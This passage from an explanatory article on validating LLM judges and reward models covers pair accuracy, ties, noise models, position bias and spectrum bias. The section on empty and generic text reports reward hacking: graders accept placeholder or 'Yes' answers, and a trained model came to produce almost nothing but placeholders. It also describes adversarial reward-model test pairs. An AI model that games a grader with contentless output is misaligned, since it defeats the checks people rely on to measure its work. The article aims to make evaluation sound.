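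The Rwandan study by Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, is harder to diagnose. Language models and local clinicians answered medical questions submitted by community health workers. Five LLM judges and six other clinicians then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, matched the clinicians on only four of the criteria. The judges gave nearly all of about 3,000 answers a perfect score on the criterion for potential demographic bias, while the clinicians saw problems in some of them.

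The judges had four examples of human scores and the full rubric, which mentioned bias. But the rubric used one broad question per criterion for every case. HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, gives each case its own specific yes-or-no criteria. HealthBench reported that GPT-4.1 matched human experts on all 34 criteria evaluated. Williams and colleagues consider rubric design a possible reason for the difference, along with the clinicians' knowledge of local practice. Missing local knowledge doesn't seem to fully explain the difference, because the judges did not fail in the same way on a separate criterion about understanding the local context. The clinicians may also have been wrong in some cases, since there was no objective standard of bias.

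Extreme-contrast pairs could help show whether a failure comes from the question or the judge. A validator could take a sound answer about chest pain and write a second version that dismisses the symptoms as anxiety because the patient is a woman. If the judge gives both versions full marks for avoiding bias, the validator can replace the broad question with a specific one, such as whether the advice would differ for a man with the same symptoms. If the judge still can't tell the versions apart, the problem is more likely the judge than the question.

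### Scores that crowd at the top

Under the strict rule, a tie on an obvious pair counts as a failure, but it points to a different problem than a reversed verdict does. A grader that gives both summaries a 9 may have detected the error without lowering the score by a whole point.

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judges score preferred and rejected answers to 5,000 prompts. On a scale from 1 to 10, some judges gave even the rejected answers an average score between 7 and 8. The researchers measured agreement with GPT-4's preferences twice, counting ties first as wrong and then as right. From these two figures, we can calculate how often a judge tied the answers and how often it scored the rejected one higher. The results for Llama 3 70B were as follows.

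| Scale | Preferred answer scored higher | Tie | Rejected answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |

On the shorter scale, the low accuracy came mostly from ties. The longer scale turned many ties into correct verdicts, but some into wrong ones. These pairs were not all obvious and the labels came from another model, so even a good grader would have missed some.

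Girrbach and colleagues also tested a way to get finer scores from the same judge. Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible number. The judge's rating can be the average of those numbers, weighted by their probabilities:

S = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + … + 10 × p(10)

Suppose the grader's most likely score is 9 for both summaries. For the good summary, it gives 8 a probability of 0.1, 9 a probability of 0.6 and 10 a probability of 0.3, so S is 9.2. For the damaged one, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, so S is 8.7, which breaks the tie. Across several benchmarks, this method and a similar one matched or beat ordinary 10-point scores for most judges, with gains in average accuracy of up to 5 percentage points. This method works only if the model's provider makes the probabilities available.

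Another remedy is to replace one overall score with many small checks. Fahimi and colleagues compared eight models' summaries of contracts, and the average hallucination scores differed by only 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then had a model list the people, organisations and other entities in each contract, with their main attributes, and check which of these each summary preserved. The share preserved ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. This wider spread does not prove that the new measure is more accurate, and they did not compare it with human preferences. The new measure also covers only what a summary omits, so it would suit the pairs with omitted findings better than those with invented results.

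Some models crowd their scores into a much narrower range than others. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two GPT-OSS judges used most of a 10-point scale for solutions to research-level mathematics problems, while two Qwen 3 judges scored the same solutions close to 10. Rewording the prompt shifted the GPT-OSS scores but hardly changed the order of the solutions. If neither a new scale nor a direct comparison separates the two outputs, the only remedy left may be another model. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) found that more capable judges were generally better at telling right answers from wrong ones and less affected by the choice of scale.

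High scores alone are not a reason to reject a grader. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, how harshly a grader scored was largely separate from how well its scores correlated with human scores. A lenient grader can still separate good outputs from bad ones if it scores the bad ones far enough below the maximum for the good ones to score higher.

### Missing knowledge and the Polish legal exam

Some pairs are obvious only to people who know the subject. Suppose a paper reports a hazard ratio of 0.7 for strokes, which means the risk was lower with the drug. An expert will quickly see that a summary claiming a higher risk is wrong, but a grader that does not know what a hazard ratio is may miss the error. The validator can add a sentence explaining the term to the prompt and run the pair again. If the verdict is now correct, the grader lacked the knowledge and may be usable with reference material.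 Gupta and colleagues warn that Bloom is less suitable for checking difficult mathematical solutions or whether code works, because the judge may not be capable enough.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o graded poorly even though it had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. Three models took the entrance exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. In the written part, each model drafted a judgment in a fictional case, and both GPT-4o and the official examining committee marked the drafts.

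| Author of the draft | Committee's mark out of 100 | GPT-4o's mark out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 |

The committee's marks for the best and worst drafts were 29 points apart, and GPT-4o's were 5 points apart. With a pass mark of 50, the committee failed all three drafts and GPT-4o passed them all. Pair accuracy would not have shown most of this, because GPT-4o put Bielik's draft last, as the committee did, and so ordered both large-gap pairs correctly. But its margins were only 3 and 5 points, and a second run could have reversed them.

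The marks for individual criteria help explain the failure. For the use of legal provisions, worth 30 points, the committee gave every draft 0 and GPT-4o gave every draft 28. Judging whether a provision applies takes legal knowledge, although GPT-4o had the correct analysis in its prompt. Its marks for the construction of the judgment are harder to excuse. Bielik's draft had an incomplete header and no signatures, and it did not properly identify the parties. The committee gave it 1 point out of 20, while GPT-4o gave it 15, the same mark it gave the much better draft by GPT-4.1.

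Noticing a missing signature takes very little legal knowledge, so GPT-4o may have responded mainly to the overall appearance of the text. The committee remarked that some drafts looked convincing until read closely. The study shows that a judge may not use the right answer even when given it, but it covers only three drafts, one case and one judge, GPT-4o, which is now old, so it cannot show how often current judges fail in this way.

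### Empty and generic text

A grader that accepts text with no relevant content has a more basic problem. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in a paper also called *Judging the Judges*, tested judges on trivia questions that came with reference answers. They submitted four kinds of dummy answer: "Yes" every time, "Sure" every time, a repetition of the question, and an exact copy of a reference answer, which was the only correct one.

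Most of the judges rejected the repeated question, but some accepted many of the answers that just said "Yes" or "Sure". Llama 2 70B was among the worst, even though it agreed fairly well with human markers on ordinary answers. Some judges also rejected a few of the exact copies. Thakur and colleagues suggest that a judge given an irrelevant answer may mark the reference answer instead, but they did not test this. They also estimated that most of the judges tended to answer "correct" when unsure.

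These judges are obsolete, but the problem persists. Giving the same contentless output to every prompt has earned high scores on automatic benchmarks, and *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that graders that have the reference answer can wrongly reward superficial patterns. *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a grader failed to mark meaningless placeholder answers as wrong, and the model being trained soon produced almost nothing but placeholders.

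Not every grader has this weakness. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) added meaningless text to responses and found that a scoring system based on a language model did not give higher scores for it. Repeating the whole response lowered the score. The summary grader therefore needs its own check. The validator could write one paragraph that would fit almost any paper, saying that the study addresses an important question and has implications for practice, and pair it with each of 20 good summaries. If the grader rates the generic paragraph above a good summary even once or twice, the validator should not use the grader to train models or select outputs.

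### The order of the checks

The cheapest checks come first, and nobody can interpret a change to the rubric while the labels or the parser may still be wrong.

1. **Inspect the pair.** Someone who has not seen the label or the verdict scores both outputs.
2. **Check the parsing.** If the parser is at fault, the validator corrects it and reads every reply again, because the same bug may have turned some wrong verdicts into correct ones.
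3. **Check the rubric and the scale.** A person applies the same rubric to the pair. Any change to the rubric or scale means a new set of test pairs.
4. **Replace the grader.** This is the right conclusion if the pair is sound, the code recorded the verdict correctly, a person using the rubric gets the pair right, and the grader still fails.

Suppose these checks explain the summary grader's 12 failures as follows. Two pairs had no real difference in quality, and the parser misread the verdicts on three others. In five pairs, the worse summary omitted findings, but the rubric does not mention completeness. In the last two, the worse summary reversed a conclusion, and the grader rated it as highly as the correct one. The validator should add completeness to the rubric and test the grader again on new pairs. If the grader still misses reversed conclusions, even with the relevant facts in the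 prompt, it is unsuitable for scoring accuracy.

Deleting faulty pairs inflates a grader's accuracy if the validator looks for them only among the pairs the grader failed. For example, suppose a grader gets 88 of 100 pairs right, and a fussy reader would find something debatable in half of all pairs, whether or not the grader got them right. If the reader checks only the 12 failures and deletes 6, the accuracy rises from 88% to 88/94, or about 94%. If the reader applies the same standard to all 100 pairs, 50 remain, of which the grader got 44 right, so the accuracy is still 88%.

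Deletions are acceptable if they do not depend on the grader's verdicts. Williams and colleagues removed 18 question-answer pairs because the clinicians could not resolve their disagreements about them, and reported the number. In the summary test, an expert who does not know which pairs the grader failed could recheck all 100, or at least the 12 failures mixed with 12 passes. The validator should then publish the original result next to the corrected one, with the reason for each deletion.

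A failed check is also worth reporting. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether models that review documents notice clauses that are no longer in force. The plan required the scoring code to agree with a human on 95% of a sample of replies, but it agreed on only 35 of 50, or 70%. The paper reports the missed target and also gives the results under looser scoring rules. The rule made a large difference for one reviewer, a Gemma model, which caught 76% of the outdated clauses if any objection counted but only 24% if it had to name the right clause and the right reason.

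## How accuracy falls as the quality gap shrinks

A grader that orders every obvious pair correctly will still make mistakes on closer ones. Two graders with the same near-perfect score on obvious pairs can differ a great deal in how small the quality gap gets before those mistakes begin, and a simple model from psychology explains why.

### A grader with noise

The model goes back to Thurstone, the psychologist whose attitude scale separated church members from non-churchgoers. Suppose outputs A and B have true qualities q_A and q_B on a stated scale, and A is better. The grader does not measure quality exactly. It gives each output an internal score equal to the output's quality plus an error, u:

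s_A = q_A + u_A

s_B = q_B + u_B

The grader prefers A if s_A is larger than s_B, which happens whenever u_B − u_A is smaller than the quality gap, g = q_A − q_B. Thurstone assumed that the errors follow a normal distribution. If they are independent and have an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of σ√2. Therefore

P(correct) = Φ(g / (σ√2))

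where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Accuracy is 50% when there is no gap. With a σ of 1 point, it is 76% at a gap of 1, 92% at a gap of 2 and 99.8% at a gap of 4.

The errors can stay the same from one call to the next. In the repeated calls described earlier, some judges almost always gave the same verdict on the same prompt. For such a judge, u is a fixed misjudgment of a particular output, such as overrating a summary for its confident tone. P(correct) is then the share of pairs with gap g that the judge orders correctly, and repeating the calls will not raise it.

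The Bradley–Terry model replaces the normal curve with a logistic one:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−kg))

The slope, k, measures how strongly the grader responds to each point of quality. The formula is the same as the one for reward models in the first section, with the reward equal to k times the quality. The odds of a correct verdict are exp(kg), so each extra point in the quality gap multiplies them by exp(k).

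The two curves are almost the same at small gaps. With k at 1 and σ√2 at 1.7, both give an accuracy of about 72% or 73% at a gap of 1 and 88% at a gap of 2. But at a gap of 8, the logistic curve predicts one error in about 3,000 pairs and the normal curve one in about 800,000. Few validators will run enough pairs to tell which is more accurate. A real grader may do worse than either curve predicts, because it may have a blind spot, such as missing negations, that still causes errors when the gap is large.

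### Two graders with different slopes

Suppose a sharp grader has a logistic slope of 1 per point and a blunt grader has a slope of 0.5. The last column of the table shows how many pairs each must judge for the expected difference in their accuracy to be twice its standard error (the typical size of its random error), assuming their mistakes are independent.

| Quality gap | Sharp grader | Blunt grader | Difference in points | Pairs needed |
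|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.97% | 98.2% | 1.8 | 231 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 88.1% | 10.1 | 48 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 73.1% | 15.0 | 54 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 62.2% | 10.9 | 146 |

On 100 pairs with a quality gap of 8 and a pass mark of 96, the sharp grader passes almost every time and the blunt one about 96% of the time. At a gap of 1, the sharp grader makes 27 mistakes per 100 pairs and the blunt one 38, so both are fairly close to guessing. Pairs with a mid-sized gap separate these two graders most efficiently, better than very wide or very narrow gaps.

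At a gap of 8, the blunt grader is 54 times as likely as the sharp one to get a given pair wrong, but the sharp grader is only 1.02 times as likely as the blunt one to get it right. At a gap of 1, the two ratios are nearly equal, at 1.4 and 1.2.

Some recent methods estimate a slope for each judge in a panel. *Who can we trust?* (2026) adds this slope to the Bradley–Terry model and estimates it from the judges' comparisons, without human labels. Judges with steeper slopes also tended to produce fewer cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) uses the slopes to give less weight to judges that discriminate poorly. It assigns each judge one slope for all tasks and assumes judges make mistakes independently. If every judge favours long answers, the estimated quality scale will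 partly measure length, and the judge with the strongest bias toward length could get the steepest slope. These methods are therefore better suited to combining judges than to validating them.

### A constant bias worth one point

A grader can also have a bias that does not depend on the gap. Suppose the sharp grader adds one point to any summary with bullet points. Its chance of a correct verdict becomes

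P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(g + b)))

where b is +1 if only the better summary has bullets and −1 if only the worse one does.

| Quality gap | No bullets | Bullets in the better summary | Bullets in the worse summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.99% | 99.91% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.3% | 95.3% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 95.3% | 73.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 88.1% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 81.8% | 37.8% |

Moving the bullets from the better summary to the worse one changes fewer than one verdict in 1,000 when the quality gap is 8 points. When the gap is half a point, the same change cuts accuracy by more than half, and the grader then usually prefers the worse summary.

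Average accuracy mostly hides this effect. If the better and the worse summary are equally likely to have the bullets, accuracy at a gap of 1 is 69%, only 4 points lower than without the bias. The bias does much more damage when it always favours the same side, for example because one of the two models being compared always writes in bullets.

The same calculation applies to position bias, with b as the advantage of coming first, so a validator who wants to measure that bias also has to swap the order within pairs that are closer in quality.

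### GPT-4 and human votes on MT-Bench

The first widely used evidence comes from Zheng and colleagues, who in 2023 had six chatbots, from the weak LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, answer the 80 two-part questions in MT-Bench, which cover subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers, and GPT-4 judged the answers as well. GPT-4's agreement with the human voters rose with the difference between two chatbots' win rates, from 70% for evenly matched chatbots to nearly 100% for very unequal ones.

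Part of this rise would occur even with a judge that never read the answers. If people prefer the stronger chatbot in 95% of their votes, a judge that always picks that chatbot agrees with them 95% of the time. If people split evenly between two chatbots, the same judge agrees with them only 50% of the time. The 70% agreement for evenly matched chatbots is therefore better evidence of GPT-4's ability than the near-perfect agreement for chatbots of clearly different quality.

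The analysis also left out ties, including pairs on which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order was swapped. On the first part of the questions, this reduced 1,343 comparisons to 859. Overall agreement was 85% without ties and 66% with them. Guessing would give 50% and 33%, respectively. Ties are probably more common between evenly matched chatbots, so leaving them out may understate how much harder those chatbots were to compare.

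In a smaller experiment in the same study, GPT-4's position bias faded as the quality gap grew. GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5's answers with those of three other chatbots, in both orders. In a separate test, it compared two answers GPT-3.5 had written to the same question.

| Source of the two answers | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first position | Favoured the second position |
|---|---|---|---|
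| GPT-3.5 twice | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 | 67.5% | 23.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B | 73.8% | 23.8% | 2.5% |
| GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B | 98.8% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

When GPT-4 scored answers one at a time, GPT-3.5 averaged 7.94 out of 10, Vicuna-13B 6.39 and LLaMA-13B 2.61. A validator who tested GPT-4 only on comparisons between GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B would have found almost no position bias, but with the same prompt GPT-4 favoured the first answer in 30% of the pairs closest in quality.

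### RewardBench's easy, medium and hard pairs

*RewardBench: Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on pairs of MT-Bench answers with three sizes of quality gap. GPT-4 had scored the answers from 1 to 10. The easy set paired answers that scored 10 with answers that scored 1, the medium set paired 9 with 2 to 5, and the hard set paired 7 or 8 with 5 or 6. The researchers then checked every pair by hand. The table shows the pair accuracy of five reward models.

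| Reward model | Easy (28 pairs) | Medium (40 pairs) | Hard (37 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 100% | 100% | 78.4% |
| Pair-preference model, Llama 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 75.7% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 100% | 97.5% | 78.4% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 96.4% | 97.5% | 78.4% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 96.4% | 95.0% | 91.9% |

Accuracy changed little when the gap narrowed from 9 points to between 4 and 7, but fell by about 20 percentage points for four of the five models when the gap narrowed to between 1 and 3. The logistic model, with a slope of 0.65 per point, predicts this pattern. At the midpoints of the three sets, it predicts accuracy of 99.7% for a gap of 9, 97% for 5.5 and 79% for 2.

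The fit is tentative because the sets are small. A score of 78.4% is 29 correct pairs out of 37, and its Wilson interval runs from 63% to 89%. GPT-4 also assigned the scores used to measure the gaps, so some of the hard pairs may differ less in quality than their scores suggest, or not at all. Two later versions of GPT-4 got every easy and medium pair right but only 83.8% and 86.5% of the hard ones.

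RewardBench's summary scores show a much larger drop. Its Chat category includes the easy and medium sets along with other pairs, and its Chat Hard category includes the hard set. Several reward models scored 97% to 99% on Chat and 50% to 66% on Chat Hard. A smaller quality gap may not be the only cause of this drop, because 319 of the 456 pairs in Chat Hard are adversarial. In many of these, the worse answer is a polished reply to a slightly different instruction. The gap in quality may be large to anyone who reads the instruction carefully, but a grader that relies on style will not detect it.

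The subset scores help separate the effect of a smaller quality gap from that of misleading answers. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, which scored 99.4% on Chat and 65.1% on Chat Hard, got 88% of the 137 ordinary pairs in Chat Hard right but only 55% of the adversarial ones. Starling-RM-34B got 91% of the ordinary pairs right but only 43% of the adversarial ones, which is worse than guessing. Most of the drop for these two models therefore comes from misleading answers, not a smaller gap. Lower scores on RewardBench 2, the harder successor, may also have causes other than close quality.

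### A relation that is partly built in

*Judging the Judges: A Systematic Study of Position Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of position bias and the quality gap. It covers more than 150,000 verdicts from 15 judges on MT-Bench and DevBench, a benchmark of software-development tasks. Each judge compared the answers of about 40 models with a fixed baseline, in both orders. The baseline was Vicuna-13B for MT-Bench and a human solution for DevBench.

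When the order of the answers was swapped, judges were least consistent if a model and the baseline were about equal, and more consistent as the gap between them grew in either direction. For every judge, consistency formed a U-shaped curve when plotted against the model's win rate. In a regression on the MT-Bench results, removing the quality gap worsened the prediction of consistency about as much as removing the judge's identity did. On DevBench, the judge's identity mattered much more than the gap.

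However, Shi and colleagues calculated the gap from the judges' own verdicts. When a judge changed its verdict after the swap, they counted the pair as a tie. Let w be the share of pairs that a model wins in both orders, l the share it loses in both, t the share of consistent ties and i the share of inconsistent verdicts. Then

win rate = w + (t + i)/2

gap = |win rate − 1/2| = |w − l| / 2

consistency = w + l + t

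The difference between w and l cannot be larger than their sum, so the gap cannot exceed half the consistency. A gap of 0.45, for example, requires consistency of at least 90%. The arithmetic therefore guarantees high consistency at the two ends of the curve, however the judges behave.

Inconsistency also makes the gap look smaller than it is. Suppose a model wins 90% of a judge's consistent verdicts on each of two tasks, with no consistent ties. If the judge is consistent on 90% of pairs in the first task and 50% in the second, the measured gaps are 0.36 and 0.20. A judge that always answers "A" has zero consistency and produces a measured gap of zero, even when comparing an excellent answer with gibberish.

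Shi and colleagues made this choice because a win rate based only on consistent verdicts ignores pairs that a judge finds too close to call, and those are the pairs where position bias is most likely. But it means that their results cannot show how much of the relation is due to quality. Consistency need not be low in the middle of the curve, since a model could consistently win half of its pairs and consistently lose the other half. The dip there is therefore better evidence of an effect of quality than the high ends are, but inconsistent judging also pushes win rates towards the middle. An independent measure of quality is needed to separate the two explanations.

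### Current judges with a gap from human ratings

*Pair Difficulty Matters* provides that measure for six small judges, including two from the GPT-5.4 family. The judges compared 200 school reading passages for ease of understanding and 200 student essays for quality, judging each pair in both orders. The gaps between passages came from teachers' comparisons, and the gaps between essays came from human scores of 1 to 6. The table gives the share of pairs that received the same verdict in both orders, for the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps and the quarter with the largest.

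| Judge | Passages, smallest gaps | Passages, largest gaps | Essays, smallest gaps | Essays, largest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 72% | 90% | 74% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66% | 96% | 62% | 84% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 70% | 92% | 65% | 94% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 73% | 97% | 77% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9% | 46% | 19% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 57% | 96% | 78% | 95% |

Consistency rose with the gap in all 12 comparisons. The definition of the gap does not use the judges' verdicts, so it cannot explain this rise. The relation that Shi and colleagues reported therefore seems to be real, although it appears stronger in their data than it is.

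Gemma 3 4B behaves like a grader with a very large constant bias. On the passages, it gave the same verdict in both orders for only 22% of all pairs, and when its verdicts conflicted, it almost always chose the first text. Yet a ranking built from its verdicts in both orders correlated at 0.68 with the human ranking. The correlation for GPT-5.4 nano, which was consistent on 78% of pairs, was 0.69. Using both orders cancels much of the bias, and the pairs with large quality gaps still provide enough information to rank the texts.

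A judge can be consistent without being accurate, because it can prefer the worse text in both orders. But across the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, consistency on the largest gaps had a correlation of 0.90 with how well the judge reproduced the human ranking, compared with 0.25 for the smallest gaps. The largest gaps were informative because the judges were still far from perfect on the easiest quarter of pairs, which for the essays included gaps as small as 2 points on a 6-point scale. Pairs stop being informative when every grader gets them right, which is why obvious pairs hardly separated the sharp and blunt graders in the example.

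The researchers chose small models partly because larger ones reach a ceiling on these texts, and they expect close pairs to matter more as judges improve. Their results therefore support the general shape of the curve but do not show how steeply accuracy falls for the best current models.

Judges that can declare a tie may do so more often as the quality gap shrinks. This happened in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, which had judges compare search results with different relevance grades. When the judges did choose a winner, even the least accurate one was right more than 85% of the time.

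The noise model can produce the same pattern. If the sharp grader declares a tie whenever its internal scores differ by less than 1 point, then at a gap of 1 it gets 50% of pairs right, gets 12% wrong and calls 38% ties. Its accuracy is 81% if the validator leaves out the ties and 50% if they count as wrong. A curve of accuracy against gap should therefore be reported with the share of ties at each gap.

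### Close pairs have uncertain labels

People also get worse at picking the better answer as the gap shrinks. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* picked the excellent answer less often when the alternative was good than when it was intermediate. On MT-Bench, two people who both chose a winner agreed on 81% of votes for the first part of the questions. When a voter disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them GPT-4's reasoning. Voters considered it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some may have deferred to a fluent explanation, but many of the original votes were clearly not firm. According to *Pair Difficulty Matters*, nobody has systematically studied how closely disagreement between annotators follows the size of the gap.

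Wrong labels lower the measured accuracy of a good grader. If the grader is right on a share a of pairs, the labels are right on a share r, and their errors are independent, then

measured accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − r)

The second term counts the pairs where the grader and the label are both wrong and therefore agree. Suppose the labeler's accuracy follows the same curve as the sharp grader's. At a gap of 8, almost every label is right, so the measured accuracy is close to the true accuracy. At a gap of 1, only 73% of the labels are right. A perfect grader would then score 73% instead of 100%, the sharp grader 61% instead of 73%, and the blunt grader 56% instead of 62%.

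The difference between the sharp and blunt graders shrinks from 10.9 points to 5.0, so detecting it with the same confidence takes about 770 pairs, compared with 146 if the labels are perfect. The formula also fails if the grader and the labeller share a bias. For example, if both favour longer summaries, they will make the same mistakes, and the measured accuracy can be higher than the true one.

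Lambert and colleagues note that disagreement between annotators limits accuracy on some older preference datasets to between 60% and 70%. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM scored 62.3% on one of them, OpenAI's set of human preferences between summaries. That is 37 points below its score on Chat, but the model did not necessarily misjudge more than a third of the pairs, because disagreement between annotators also lowers the score. Any estimate of a detection threshold, the smallest gap at which a grader reaches a stated accuracy, has to allow for this disagreement.

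## When a test made of easy pairs misleads about real use

A grader's pair accuracy is an average over the pairs in the test, so it depends on the mix of pairs as well as on the grader. Suppose the summary grader is right on 99% of extreme-contrast pairs and 60% of close ones. If 80% of the pairs in the test are extreme, its accuracy is

0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 60% = 91.2%

A developer then uses the grader to choose between drafts, and in 90% of the choices the two drafts are close in quality. Its accuracy is now

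0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 60% = 63.9%

The mix of pairs can also change which of two graders looks better. In this invented example, grader V is the one above, and grader W is slightly worse than V on extreme pairs but better on close ones.

| Grader | Extreme pairs | Close pairs | Test with 80% extreme pairs | Use with 90% close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 99% | 60% | 91.2% | 63.9% |
| W | 95% | 70% | 90.0% | 72.5% |

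A team that relied on the test would pick V and get about 36 wrong choices per 100 in use, instead of about 28 with W. If the validator reports accuracy separately for extreme and close pairs, readers can calculate the error rate for their own mix of pairs.

### Spectrum bias in medical tests

Medical researchers have discussed this problem since 1978, when Ransohoff and Feinstein observed that a study can misrepresent a diagnostic test if it includes too narrow a range of people with and without the disease. In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain that most diseases come in degrees and every test has some error, so a test is much more likely to misclassify people whose true values are near the cut-off for diagnosis than people far from it. A pregnancy test, for example, would look better in an antenatal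 clinic, where nearly everyone is either definitely pregnant or there to keep someone company, than in the wider community, which includes women in the very early stages of pregnancy.

Usher-Smith and colleagues give a hypothetical example of the consequences. A doctor reads two reports on a test for bacterial infection. The first compares infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with controls from an orthopaedic clinic. It gives a sensitivity (the share of infected people who test positive) and a specificity (the share of uninfected people who test negative) of 97% each. The second covers the general population and gives a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. Suppose 100 of the doctor's 1,000 patients with respiratory symptoms have a bacterial infection. If the first report's figures apply, 97 infected and 27 uninfected patients will test positive, so a positive result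 means a 78% chance of infection. If the second report's figures apply, 72 infected and 72 uninfected patients will test positive, so the chance is only 50%.

The best-known estimate of the inflation comes from Lijmer and colleagues, who reviewed 184 studies of diagnostic tests in 1999. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, they found that studies that recruited patients and controls separately overestimated the diagnostic odds ratio about threefold. This ratio is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. A threefold increase is smaller than it sounds, because for a test with a true sensitivity and specificity of 80%, it is equivalent to raising both to about 87%.

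A later analysis of 487 studies, *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2006), estimated the inflation at 4.9 times for studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls, but the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3, so the result is also compatible with no inflation. There is strong reason to expect inflation, but its size varies too much between tests to correct for it with a standard factor.

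For a grader, the quality gap corresponds to the distance from the cut-off. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the same inflation in the validation of AI systems that read scans, which occurs because comparing clear cases with healthy people leaves out conditions that resemble the disease. In the summary test, the equivalent omission would be a polished, mostly accurate summary with one serious error. People who validate graders have an advantage over medical researchers because they can make pairs with any quality gap, while medical researchers have to work with the patients they find.

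### Extreme groups and outlier systems

Psychologists often select only people with very high or very low scores on some measure. *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach* (Preacher, Rucker and colleagues, 2005) re-examined this practice. Selecting this way increases statistical power, the chance of detecting a relation that exists, but it has drawbacks that researchers often overlook. For example, it produces higher correlations than those in the population as a whole.

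Suppose a grader's scores have a correlation of 0.50 with expert scores across all outputs, and both sets of scores follow a normal distribution. If the validator keeps only the quarters of outputs that experts scored highest and lowest, the correlation rises to about 0.62, and with only the top and bottom tenths, to about 0.72. The slope, which is the average change in the grader's score for each point of expert score, stays the same, so it is safer than the correlation to carry over from an extreme test to ordinary outputs.

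Reliability statistics have the same weakness. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* examined KR-20, a coefficient that measures how consistently the items of a checklist rank a set of answers. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, the coefficient rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as the answers varied more in quality. On the real answers, it was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so a perfect judge would have received almost the same coefficient.

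In machine translation, Mathur and colleagues similarly showed in 2020 that a few outlier systems could make an automatic metric look much more trustworthy than it was. Invented scores for six translation systems show how this can happen.

| System | Human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 33 |
| 2 | 71 | 31 |
| 3 | 72 | 31 |
| 4 | 73 | 33 |
| 5 | 74 | 32 |
| 6 | 40 | 15 |

The correlation between the metric and the human scores is 0.99 across all six systems but exactly zero across the first five. The metric correctly identifies system 6 as bad, but it can't help a developer choose the best of the other five. Deutsch and colleagues reported a similar problem in summarization in 2022. When they compared only systems whose automatic scores were close, as researchers usually do, the popular metric ROUGE had a correlation of around zero with human judgments.

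### Correlation across prompts and within a prompt

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* measured the effect on a decision that developers often leave to graders, which is picking the best of several answers. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Three of the answers came from Llama 3.3 70B, one of them with different instructions, and the fourth came from a larger Llama model. The data included a reference score for each answer, which served as the standard of quality.

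Over all the answers together, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. Many teams would accept that figure, but it combines two kinds of agreement. Each score can be split into two parts:

score = average score for the prompt + deviation of this answer from that average

Some prompts receive poor answers from every model, and both the judge and the reference score all of those answers low. This raises the overall correlation between their scores but does not help anyone choose among answers to the same prompt. That choice depends only on how far each answer's score deviates from the prompt's average. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. The correlation between the judge's deviations and the reference's was only 0.27.

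The study also measured how much the judge's choices improved the result:

recovery = (quality of the judge's choices − quality of random choices) / (quality of the best answers − quality of random choices)

Recovery is 0% for a judge that chooses at random and 100% for one that always finds the best answer. Suppose four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A judge that gives all four the same score leaves the choice to chance, so the expected quality of the chosen answer is about 0.74 and the recovery is zero. GPT-5 had a recovery of 21.0% over the whole dataset and picked the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for guessing. Ties were a large part of the problem. In a sample of 500 prompts, 99% had more than one answer with the top score.

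Each prompt also had a fifth answer, which a model had written badly on purpose. Including it changed all the results.

| Answers included | Overall correlation | Pairs in the right order, without ties | Recovery |
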